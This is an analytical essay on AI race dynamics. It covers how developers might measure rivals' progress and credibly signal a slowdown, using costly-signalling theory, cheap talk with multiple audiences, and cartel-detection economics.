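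Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily solve the problem of different data by creating one test set for all the leading companies. They are more worried about cheating. A model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies normally want their models to look good on tests, but a company close to an agreed limit would want its model to look bad. When a measure has consequences, a rival therefore has to consider whether the developer would benefit from overstating or understating its model's capabilities.

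A difference in loss is also hard to convert into a lead because nobody knows how predictable the text is in principle, and therefore what the lowest possible loss is. Pachocki expects progress on perplexity to slow as models approach that limit, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in intelligence. A gap of 0.02 between two companies might therefore be a small lead when both are near 0.9 and a large one when both are near 0.7.

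Still, competitors learned from the exchange. They had been guessing whether OpenAI's pretraining was improving quickly, and now know that the improvement sped up sharply in 2026 and that an internal model has gone further than GPT-6.2. Kaplan would have companies look beyond loss and use an index of finished models, with outside auditors stationed inside companies to check the systems that nobody else can reach.

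### The best of several rivals

A developer deciding how fast to go may only need to know how good its best rival is. In the earlier dice comparison, having several companies made the best one easier to predict. Whether this holds for AI depends on how the rivals' hidden capabilities are distributed.

Suppose, as an illustration in invented units, that each rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With one rival, the standard deviation (a measure of how far the true value typically lies from the average) is 0.29. With five rivals, the standard deviation of the best one's capability is 0.14. It is smaller because the scale has a maximum. The average capability of the best rival rises from 0.50 to 0.83, so a developer with five rivals faces a stronger best rival on average but can predict its capability more accurately.

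An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 describes a case in which most rivals have made little hidden progress and a few have made a lot, with no upper limit. As the number of rivals increases from one to five, the standard deviation of the best rival's level rises from 1.00 to 1.21. The chance that this level is above 3, or three times the average for a single rival, rises from 5 to about 23 per cent. The comparison also includes a bell curve, which allows large leaps but makes them very rare.

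| How capability is distributed | 1 rival | 2 rivals | 5 rivals | 9 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.24 |

Each number is the standard deviation of the best rival's level. For *n* rivals, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is *n*/((*n* + 1)²(*n* + 2)) in the uniform case and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² in the exponential case. Each extra rival adds less to the exponential variance than the one before, so most of the increase comes from the first few extra rivals.

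More rivals therefore make the front of the race harder to judge only if surprise leaps are fairly likely. Even in the exponential case, the uncertainty shrinks relative to the best rival's expected level, which rises from 1.00 to 2.28. But for some decisions the absolute error matters, such as when a developer wants to know whether its six-month lead is safe.

In all three cases, it gets harder to tell which rival leads as the number of rivals grows. With one rival there is only one candidate, but with five equally promising ones, a guess is right 20 per cent of the time. Identifying the leader matters to a government that wants to inspect or negotiate with it, but much less to a company that only wants to know how closely its rivals are following.

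The illustration, like the dice example, assumes that rivals are independent, but adding more rivals doesn't reduce uncertainty about the methods and chips they share. If half the variance in the bell-curve case is shared, the standard deviation with five rivals is 0.85, compared with 0.67 if they are independent.

The visible AI race looks fairly orderly, with the leading American companies a few points apart and overtaking each other by small steps. This favours something like the bell curve as the distribution for AI. But Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, made by AI, is conceivable as soon as 2027, and McCandlish's figures suggest that a better algorithm can matter more than a bigger data centre. If one company could keep such a discovery to itself for six months, the exponential distribution would be the better guide, and ten companies would be harder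 to assess than two.

### What extra developers do to the evidence

Some kinds of evidence take about the same effort to collect however many developers there are. Epoch AI can add another company's model to its index without starting again, and each new model tested helps show how hard the tests are. Anyone can download an extra set of open weights. When there are more developers, more people also change jobs, and more teams publish their methods or rediscover each other's. These sources therefore improve with more developers, at least as a guide to the field as a whole.

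Investigations inside companies take more work as the number of rivals grows, because someone has to carry out each one separately, and much the same is true of spying. METR took 11 weeks to investigate one developer, which had invited it in. At that pace, a single team would need 99 weeks to investigate nine, while Anthropic finished training three new models in about four months. Several teams could work in parallel if enough qualified people were available.

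Data centres are harder to interpret when many developers rent space in them, because a satellite photograph doesn't show whose model is training inside. Securities filings are about as informative with many rivals as with two, because each listed company files its own and private companies file none.

The effect of more rivals on knowledge of unreleased models is less certain. Each additional developer might be hiding a strong model, but competition also discourages developers from holding models back. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by delaying Mythos. A company with nine close competitors has more to lose by waiting than a company with one distant competitor, so it will usually release sooner, and everyone can then test its model. This pressure applies only while companies want to sell their best models. Axios's sources described a debate at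 OpenAI and Anthropic about keeping future top models for internal use. If they did, rivals would have to rely on inspections, leaks and spies to learn about the most important systems.

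## How a developer can show what it intends

Better tests might one day show what an unreleased model can do, but not what its developer plans to do with it. A developer that is slowing down has to persuade its rivals, who know that a developer with no plan to slow down would say the same.

Suppose a company announces that it will hold back its next model if its competitors hold back theirs. A sincere company wants competitors to believe it, because they may then hold back too, but a company that secretly plans to keep training may want this even more, because it can pull ahead while they wait. Both kinds of company make the same announcement, so hearing it should not change how likely competitors think the company is to be sincere. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*, because they cost nothing to make and bind nobody.

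When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the call was genuine, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic could hardly have refuted him with another statement. It had itself said that a pause would need a credible way for the leading companies to show they had slowed.

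### Paying to be believed

A *costly signal* is an act or commitment that an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating. Suppose half of the developers that promise to slow down are sincere. All the sincere developers would make a certain sacrifice, but only one in five of the insincere ones would. If a developer makes the sacrifice, the probability that it is sincere rises from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent (0.5/(0.5 + 0.1)).

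The political scientist James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal in 1997. A state *sinks costs* when it spends something up front that it can't get back, whatever it does later. It *ties its hands* when it sets up a penalty that it will suffer only if it breaks its word, for example by making a promise so publicly that voters would punish its leaders for abandoning it.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two kinds of signal differ in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the final cost depends on what the state does next. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of signal, two of which scholars had not treated separately.

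| | Same cost whatever the signaller does | Cost depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs | Tied hands |

If the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the years of maintenance are *installment costs*. *Reducible costs* are costs that the signaller incurs now and can offset later by doing what it said it would. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters spends money immediately but would suffer less in a war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which did little to help the United States win a war but made a war less painful to fight.

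Quek tested all four kinds of signal in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each saw one kind of signal at one of three costs (0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly) and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

| Kind of signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
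|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made the threat more believable than no cost for every kind of cost except installments, where the difference was not statistically significant. Low costs helped only when they were reducible. For the other three kinds, the low-cost signal scored slightly below the no-cost signal, though these differences could easily be due to chance. Fearon had suspected that a half-hearted signal might backfire by revealing that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a stronger one.

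The rows are harder to compare with each other. Average scores for Country X's threats differ by more than a point even within the "no cost" column, so the wording must have affected people's answers. The experiment was also about threats to fight, while a developer that is slowing down has to convince people that it will keep a promise to hold back.

### What developers can offer

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked for the same four kinds of signal in AI. A company can tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, and sink costs by investing in testing facilities. It can accept installment costs by agreeing to ongoing verification or to a system that accounts for the chips in its data centres. CSET's examples of reducible costs include investment in models that are easier to interpret.

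A rival can learn more from some of these signals than from others. A company that plans to race also has reason to build a testing facility, because it needs to know how good its models are. It might also benefit from interpretability research if that led to better products. To judge a company's intentions, a rival has to estimate how much of the expense a racing company would have avoided. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials may misread a signal if they lack the context to assess it.

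Developers' written safety policies are their most obvious attempt at tying hands, but companies can rewrite them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scheme by the time it had a model at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude 4 Opus, its first model with third-level protections, without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete countered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were missing. If outsiders can't agree on whether a company has broken its promise, breaking it will not hurt the company much.

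According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a 2025 revision of OpenAI's policy says that the company might relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. If OpenAI had one competitor, only that company could trigger the exception, but if it had nine, any of them could, so the policy commits OpenAI to less as the number of competitors grows.

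A developer gives up more by pausing than by adopting a policy, but its motives for pausing can be unclear. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman saying that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Even a reckless company would stop to fix a serious security problem, if only to protect its models from thieves. 80,000 Hours describes OpenAI interrupting its biggest training run for a few weeks because the new Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then told the company that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rival could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was being cautious when it paused but hasty when it released the model.

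Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Predictability matters for signalling as well as for safety, because a company that decides when to pause can choose a time when pausing does it little harm, while one that has committed in advance may have to stop at a very bad time.

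### Promising not to use an advantage

Governments may one day have to make a much larger promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine that the United States seems close to building AI that would let it get its way against every other country indefinitely. They are not at all sure that such an advantage is possible, but another country might fear it enough to start a war to prevent it. The United States would then want to show that it would not use its AI to threaten other countries' survival.

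Sunk costs are a poor way to show intentions. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 5 to a restrained American government. An aggressive government values avoiding the war equally but also expects to gain 10 by dominating its rivals later, so a believable promise of restraint is worth 15 to it. The restrained government could throw away 4 to prove its good faith, but the aggressive one would be willing to do the same. The aggressive government would match any amount the restrained one was willing to give up. Installment costs have the same weakness.

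A state that is willing to fight for a territory usually values it more than one that is bluffing, so it will usually give up more to make its threat believed. With a promise of restraint, however, the insincere party has more to gain from being believed, as when a company invites its competitors to pause but means to carry on alone. A developer therefore can't show that it is sincere simply by spending a lot of money.

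A deposit might work better. In Patell and Guest's version of a reducible cost, the United States would place assets in escrow, get them back if it honoured its commitment, and lose them if it didn't. If the deposit were worth 12, an aggressive government would lose 12 to gain 10 and would have no reason to go ahead. But if domination were worth 1,000, the deposit wouldn't deter it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sum that looks enormous today might also look trivial after AI had made the economy many times larger.

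The power shift also weakens tied-hands signals. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefited, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States at all. Patell and Guest doubt that the damage to the country's reputation would fall to zero, but they don't expect it to be enough on its own to make a promise credible.

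A second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. The officials who make a promise may leave office, and those who remain may want different things once they have overwhelming power. Similarly, a new chief executive or board at an AI company can abandon a predecessor's plans. Patell and Guest argue that regular diplomacy helps a little, because repeated assurances provide newer evidence of what a government wants.

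The most ambitious option considered is to make the promise impossible to break, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers currently can't make models refuse reliably. A foreign government would also have to be sure that no secret system lacked the restriction, and that ordinary research done with AI would not produce new weapons. Finally, each system would have to pass the restriction on to any successor it helped build.

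A real adversary would be less certain that the advantage is coming than these obstacles assume. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy its rivals. The combined chance of being destroyed this way is 10 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). If American signals reduced the 40 per cent to 20, the combined chance would fall to 5 per cent, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look like the worse risk. Several imperfect measures together could therefore be worth taking even if none of them would convince a determined sceptic.

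One objection is that companies are building the AI, not the US government. Patell and Guest answer that the government could buy what it needs from them, and note that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have received military AI awards worth up to $200 million. Foreign governments may also assume that the companies and the US government are closely connected, whether or not they are. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power. These points explain why a promise from Washington would matter, but they don't show that Washington could keep it. The more companies that could reach such an advantage on their own, the more of them the government would have to control.

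Another objection is that reassuring adversaries is a concession to them. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be reassuring them for its own benefit, since even a war it won would do the country terrible harm. At some points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some capacity to win a nuclear war.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model from November to January looks like a costly signal. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026 as a way to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

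The delay may have little effect on safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), about 5 to 7 per cent of the 42 days that Anthropic is giving up.

A simple calculation suggests how the number of developers can produce such a gap. Suppose ten developers are equally likely to be the first to reach a dangerous capability. Delaying one of them by 42 days postpones the first arrival only if that developer would otherwise have been first, which has a one in ten chance. The average postponement is therefore at most 4.2 days. With two equally likely developers, it is at most 21 days. The limit for Anthropic should be higher than 4.2 days because it is nearer the front than most developers, but it is continuing its smaller-scale research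 during the delay, which would reduce the effect.

Having many close competitors might nevertheless make the delay a better signal, because more of them could overtake Anthropic in six weeks. A signal is convincing because the sender gives something up to send it, and a company can give up a lot by pausing even if the pause barely changes when the world gets dangerous AI. A delay in a crowded race could therefore be fairly strong evidence of intent even though it is a weak safety measure.

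The strength of the signal depends on what Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches points out that the company released new models on 9 November, so its current products arrived on schedule, and that it alone decides when the safety work is good enough to end the delay. In its prospectus, Anthropic attributed the delay to protecting the model's weights from theft, which a company that intended to race would also want to do. But it also warned investors there that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The legal risk of misleading investors also constrained it to some extent.

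Anthropic also says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. This is a small installment cost. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research. If rivals react as Quek's participants did to low installment costs, the rule will add little to Anthropic's credibility, even if it is useful as an experiment.

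Lifland proposes a signal that requires a much greater sacrifice. He argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to "buy time and signal seriousness to China", and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, a government that hoped to trick China into stopping might also pause, so the pause wouldn't prove good American intentions. It could still show China that someone was able to make all the American companies stop at once, which may matter just as much as showing good intentions.

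### An agreement that nobody wrote down

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

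A government that planned to hand such decisions to machines would also have had every reason to agree, since agreeing had no drawbacks. A written text would have constrained both governments slightly, because other countries and their own officials could have quoted it later. Without one, either side can say that it understood the agreement differently. Even Bessent's version leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A human is involved if an officer approves every strike, and arguably also if an officer once approved the rules by which a machine chooses its targets.

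In this case, the leaders of two powers talked face to face, which is about as simple as diplomacy gets, yet outsiders still can't tell what either side committed to. The leaders may have learned more from each other in private than the public accounts reveal, perhaps partly because each government was also speaking to voters, generals and companies at home.

### More than one audience

A developer's rivals also hear what it tells its investors. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how a second audience changes what a speaker can credibly say, even when the speaker gives up nothing by talking and nobody can check the claim.

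In their model, a speaker knows which of two situations is true, but two audiences don't. Each audience chooses between two actions and wants its action to match the true situation. The speaker's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two audiences. Let *v*₁ be the speaker's gain in situation 1 if the first audience believes the truth instead of the opposite, and let *v*₂ be the same gain in situation 2. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the corresponding gains from the second audience.

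A private message to the first audience is credible only if *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both positive. If either is negative, the speaker would rather lie in the corresponding situation, and the audience knows it. The same goes for *w*₁ and *w*₂ with the second audience. In public, the speaker has to tell both audiences the same thing, so a message is credible if the totals *v*₁ + *w*₁ and *v*₂ + *w*₂ are both at least zero.

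Suppose a developer is either slowing down or racing. If it is slowing down, it gains 3 when its rival knows this, because the rival may relax, and loses 1 when its investors know. If it is racing, it loses 2 when its rival knows and gains 3 when its investors know.

| Who hears the message | Value of the truth if slowing | Value of the truth if racing | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival only | +3 | −2 | No |
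| Investors only | −1 | +3 | No |
| Both, in public | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Both, plus a smaller rival | +3 | −1 | No |

If the developer spoke to its rival and its investors privately, it would always tell the rival that it was slowing down and the investors that it was racing, so neither could learn anything from what it said. If it was racing and publicly claimed to be slowing down, it would fool its rival but also discourage its investors, and would lose more than it gained. Each audience therefore keeps the developer honest with the other, which Farrell and Gibbons call *mutual discipline*.

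Their model has only two audiences, but the same sum can include more. The last row of the table adds a smaller rival, for which the truth is worth +1 to a developer that is slowing down and −2 to one that is racing. The racing total falls from +1 to −1. A racing developer now does better by claiming to slow down, so nobody can believe the claim, including the rival and investors who could have believed it before.

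Adding another audience could make the public message credible again. Suppose the developer also wants to hire engineers who prefer to work for the fastest company. With them, the truth about its plans is worth −1 if it is slowing down and +2 if it is racing. The totals become +2 for slowing down and +1 for racing, which restores the message's credibility.

An audience can also spoil a conversation that would have worked in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*. They give the example of summit meetings, where statesmen might only posture if they had to say everything in public. Participants in talks like those in Shenzhen could therefore learn something that they would not learn if the talks were public. Farrell and Gibbons also prove that if a speaker has good reason to be honest with each audience separately, it has good reason to be honest with both together. So an extra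 audience can do harm only if the speaker would be tempted to lie to that audience in private.

### When silence pays better

A developer that could speak credibly in public may still prefer to say nothing. Suppose that, without a statement, its rival would assume it was slowing down and its investors would assume it was racing. If it is slowing down, it gets 3 from the rival and 0 from the investors by staying silent, which is more than the total of 2 it would get by telling the truth. If it is racing, it gets 0 from the rival and 3 from the investors by staying silent, which is more than the total of 1 it would get by telling the truth.

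Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss choosing between two candidates for promotion. Both may stay with the firm as long as neither knows who will get the job, so the boss keeps quiet.

Under the opposite assumptions, where rivals fear the worst and investors suspect a slowdown, a silent developer gets −1 if it is slowing down and −2 if it is racing, so it gains by telling the truth publicly. If people in Washington suspect China of having a secret lead, a Chinese developer that is slowing down therefore has more reason to say so, provided that another audience makes the statement believable.

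### Investors as a check on Anthropic

In the worked example, investors make a slowdown believable because they would rather fund a company that races. Anthropic's investors didn't obviously react that way. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI. Suppose investors prefer a slowdown, so that revealing the truth to them is worth +1 to a company that is slowing down and −1 to one that is racing. The total for a racing company is then −3 (−2 − 1), and it would gain with investors too by pretending to slow down.

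The share price is weak evidence of what investors wanted, though. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares regardless of the essay. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier.

The White House may have been a better check on Amodei's sincerity. A company that wants to please an administration opposed to a slowdown would prefer officials to think it is racing, so Amodei risked their disapproval when he called for a slower pace. In the model, such an audience makes a claim to be slowing down more credible, as the engineers did.

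All of this requires the company to tell everyone the same thing. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) complains that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with California's law and another that it treats as the real one. A developer that can give each audience a different document is in effect sending private messages again. Leaks and public filings limit this, since a rival can compare what a company tells its investors with what it tells everyone else.

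### Testing the model on students

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested these predictions on 48 Princeton students, who played for money. A computer tossed a coin and showed the result to one player, the sender, who could report it truthfully or lie. Each receiver then chose an action without seeing the coin. Each student played 18 rounds of the game with one receiver, then 20 rounds with two receivers who heard the same message, and changed partners and roles at random.

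Battaglini and Makarov built each two-receiver game by combining two of the one-receiver games, so they could see what adding the second receiver changed. A sender whose reports are uninformative should tell the truth about half the time.

| Predicted case | Truthful in private (first receiver, second receiver) | Truthful in public |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with both | 97%, 96% | 100% |
| One receiver keeps the sender honest with the other | 96%, 72% | 92% |
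| Mutual discipline | 43%, 62.5% | 94% |
| Subversion | 97%, 72% | 80% |
| Honest with neither | 72%, 62.5% | 56% |

The most striking result is for mutual discipline, where senders whose private reports were close to random told the truth 94 per cent of the time when both receivers were listening. Subversion was weaker than the theory predicted, since senders still told the truth 80 per cent of the time when their reports should have been uninformative. Battaglini and Makarov compared each two-receiver game with both of its one-receiver parts, and senders changed their behaviour as predicted in all ten comparisons.

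Receivers did so in only eight. In the second row of the table, the second receiver should have trusted the sender, because the sender's relationship with the first receiver made honesty worthwhile. Senders told the truth 92 per cent of the time, but the second receivers acted on their reports only 17 per cent of the time. These receivers seem to have noticed their own conflict with the sender and ignored the first receiver's presence. Receivers made fewer such mistakes as they gained experience.

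A company's rivals could easily make the same mistake. They know that the company would like to deceive them, and may not consider how a lie would hurt it with investors or staff. Companies also have to guess each other's payoffs, which the students could see on a screen. Nobody in the experiment faced more than two receivers, so it can't show how people would cope with ten.

### Another rival in the audience

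A developer's claim to be slowing down is more believable if an extra audience that rewards racing also hears it, and less believable if that audience rewards slowing down. This is because the audience tempts the developer to lie in the direction it rewards. But if either kind of audience matters too much to the developer, the message becomes uninformative, because the developer will say whatever that audience wants to hear.

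Additional rivals tend to give a developer the same incentive as the first. With *n* rivals like the one in the table and the same investors, the truth is worth 3*n* − 1 in total to a developer that is slowing down and 3 − 2*n* to one that is racing. With one rival, the racing total is +1, so a public statement is credible. With two, it is −1, so no developer can persuade anyone that it is slowing down just by saying so.

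This result assumes that the developer gains as much by fooling the second rival as it did by fooling the first. If a racing developer gains 2 in total from fooling its rivals, however many there are, the racing total stays at +1 and the statement remains credible. The gain might shrink if one rival is certain to keep racing, because misleading the others then wins the developer less. More rivals could also make investors more important by giving them more companies to choose from, which would strengthen their check on a false claim to be slowing down.

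When a developer has many rivals, one costly signal can reach all of them, because they can all observe the same sacrifice. But if the developer could profit by misleading every one of them, the penalty for breaking its promise must exceed the combined gain.

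## How broken promises are detected among few and many developers

A penalty for breaking a promise works only if somebody notices the breach. If a developer promises to slow down but keeps training in secret, its rivals have to find out early enough to respond and be sure enough to accuse it. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s in price-fixing cartels, whose members also make promises that each would like to break secretly.

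### Secret price cuts

Firms that sell the same product earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can earn even more by secretly undercutting the others. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that the main difficulty for such a cartel is catching cheats. The abstract of his paper, reprinted as Stigler (2010), calls this "a problem in the theory of information".

If one seller secretly offers some customers a discount, the other sellers can't see it, but they can see customers leaving. Customers also leave for ordinary reasons, so each seller has to decide whether a rival is cheating or it has just had bad luck.

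*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (Carlton and Peltzman, 2010) compares the seller to a gambler who suspects a loaded die. The gambler expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. With a fair die and a 30 per cent chance of losing each round, he would lose at least 20 rounds out of 50 about 8 per cent of the time, at least 40 out of 100 about 2 per cent of the time, and at least 400 out of 1,000 practically never. The gambler loses 40 per cent of rounds in all three cases, but he needs a long run to be sure the die is loaded.

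Carlton and Peltzman then turn to a cartel of six sellers. A toy calculation shows why the number of sellers matters. Suppose 600 customers choose a seller at random each year, and one seller cheats with a secret discount that wins it 30 extra customers, taken equally from the others. With two sellers, the honest one loses all 30, about 2.4 times the normal random variation in its sales (a standard deviation of 12.2). With six, each honest seller loses six customers, about 0.7 times the normal variation (9.1), and would probably not suspect cheating.

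But if the five honest sellers add up their sales, they find 30 customers missing. That is 3.3 times the normal variation in their total, and better evidence than the single rival had. Getting honest figures from everyone is difficult, since the cheat will lie about its sales. At least one real cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' sales reports.

### A signal that everyone shares

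Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members have even less information. The firms agree to limit their output, but none can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand is weak.

Such a cartel can enforce its agreement with a simple rule. While the price stays above a certain level, every firm keeps output low. If the price drops below that level, every firm produces freely for several periods and then returns to the agreement. When the punishment is harsh enough, no firm gains by cheating, but price wars still happen because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger level. The firms can work out that nobody cheated, but they still have to go through with the price war, or the threat would no longer deter cheating.

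The shared price signal is less useful for detecting cheating when there are more firms. Suppose one firm secretly raises its output by 20 per cent. Total output rises by 10 per cent if there are two equal firms, but by only 3.3 per cent if there are six. Suppose random shifts in demand are normally distributed and typically move the price as much as a 5 per cent change in output would. If the firms accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of periods, the cheating triggers a price war about 64 per cent of the time with two firms and 16 per cent of the time with six.

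A pause in AI development would have the same weakness if developers policed it by tracking the whole field's progress, in perplexity or some other measure. A sudden jump could come from a secret training run or from a university group that had found a better algorithm. If the developers had agreed to resume training after such a jump, the pause could collapse even though all of them had kept their word.

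### Experiments with two to five firms

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, tested how the number of firms affects collusion in laboratory markets. Participants played firms choosing how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, in which each firm produces what is best for itself given what the others produce. Collusion means producing less than that.

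The middle columns of the table illustrate a separate case in which the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. A perfect cartel would then produce 50 in total, however many members it had.

| Firms | Total output at equilibrium | One-off gain from cheating on the cartel | Result in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 12.5% | Some collusion |
| 3 | 75 | 33% | Close to equilibrium |
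| 4 | 80 | 56% | Never collusive |
| 5 | 83 | 80% | Never collusive |

Some of the markets with four or five firms came close to perfect competition, which in the illustration means an output of 100. But these results don't isolate the effect of detection, because a member of a larger cartel also has more to gain by cheating, as the third column shows. Cooperation might therefore fail in larger groups even if every firm could see everything the others did.

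Practice helps pairs cooperate more than it helps larger groups. An earlier team had found that markets slowly became more collusive when the game lasted 1,200 periods, which is more attempts than AI developers are likely to get at a pause. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth got the same result with two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output always stayed above the equilibrium.

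Most of this laboratory evidence comes from people who couldn't talk to each other, so it applies best to developers that watch each other without negotiating. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several such studies, including one in which collusion increased as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. The difference between two firms and three is less certain, since one study found that it was not statistically significant when the participants were managers.

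### What a secret training run leaves behind

A seller that breaks a price agreement gains only by selling more, so the extra sales are evidence that it cheated. A developer that trains a model in secret may gain nothing from customers until it releases the model. Its sales could even fall before then if it diverts chips from serving customers. If it keeps the model for its own research, its sales may never reveal the secret training.

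Cartel members can also punish a price cutter by cutting their own prices the following month. Developers may have no such remedy if the cheat has used its secret model to speed up its research and is now too far ahead for them to catch up.

The sooner a breach gives a developer a decisive advantage, the harder it is to deter. Suppose rivals have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret training run. If the run needs six months to give the cheat a decisive advantage, they have a 74 per cent chance of finding it in time (1 − 0.8⁶). If it needs only two months, their chance is 36 per cent (1 − 0.8²). To deter a developer that would gain 10 from a successful breach, the penalty for getting caught has to exceed about 3.6 in the slower case and about 18 in the faster one. So a promise to slow down becomes harder to enforce as AI progress speeds up, even with just two developers.

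### Counting breaches and inspections

If each of *k* rivals independently has a 5 per cent chance of secretly breaking its promise, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. If *n* developers all inspect one another, they need *n*(*n* − 1) inspections. A common inspector that everyone trusts, such as a government that can question every company itself, needs only *n*.

| Developers | Chance that at least one rival breaks its promise | Inspections if everyone inspects everyone | Inspections by a common inspector |
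|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 22.6% | 30 | 6 |
| 10 | 37.0% | 90 | 10 |

If six developers inspect one another, each has to let in five teams of outsiders, all working for competitors. A common inspector would cut the number of inspections by four fifths, from 30 to six. With only two developers, it would not reduce the number, since each is inspected once either way.

Developers probably don't break their promises independently of one another. They may all face the same pressure from investors, and one that suspects a rival of cheating has more reason to cheat itself. In the extreme case, the rivals all keep their promises or all break them. If each has a 5 per cent chance of breaking its promise, the chance of any breach is then also 5 per cent, however many rivals there are, but a breach means that every rival has broken its promise.

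Mistaken accusations also become more likely as the number of rivals grows. If an inspection wrongly flags an honest developer 5 per cent of the time, a developer with five honest rivals has a 22.6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them accused. If the same inspection catches 80 per cent of real breaches and each rival has a 5 per cent chance of cheating, a flagged rival has about a 46 per cent chance of having cheated (0.04/(0.04 + 0.0475)). A developer that resumed training after every accusation would therefore be reacting to a false one slightly more than half the time.

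The drawback of a common inspector is that everyone depends on its judgement. If five separate teams each have a 50 per cent chance of spotting a breach, work independently and share what they find, they will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), whereas one team of the same quality will miss it half the time. A common inspector therefore has to be considerably better than each of the teams it replaces, which is probably achievable if the developers spend some of their savings on it.

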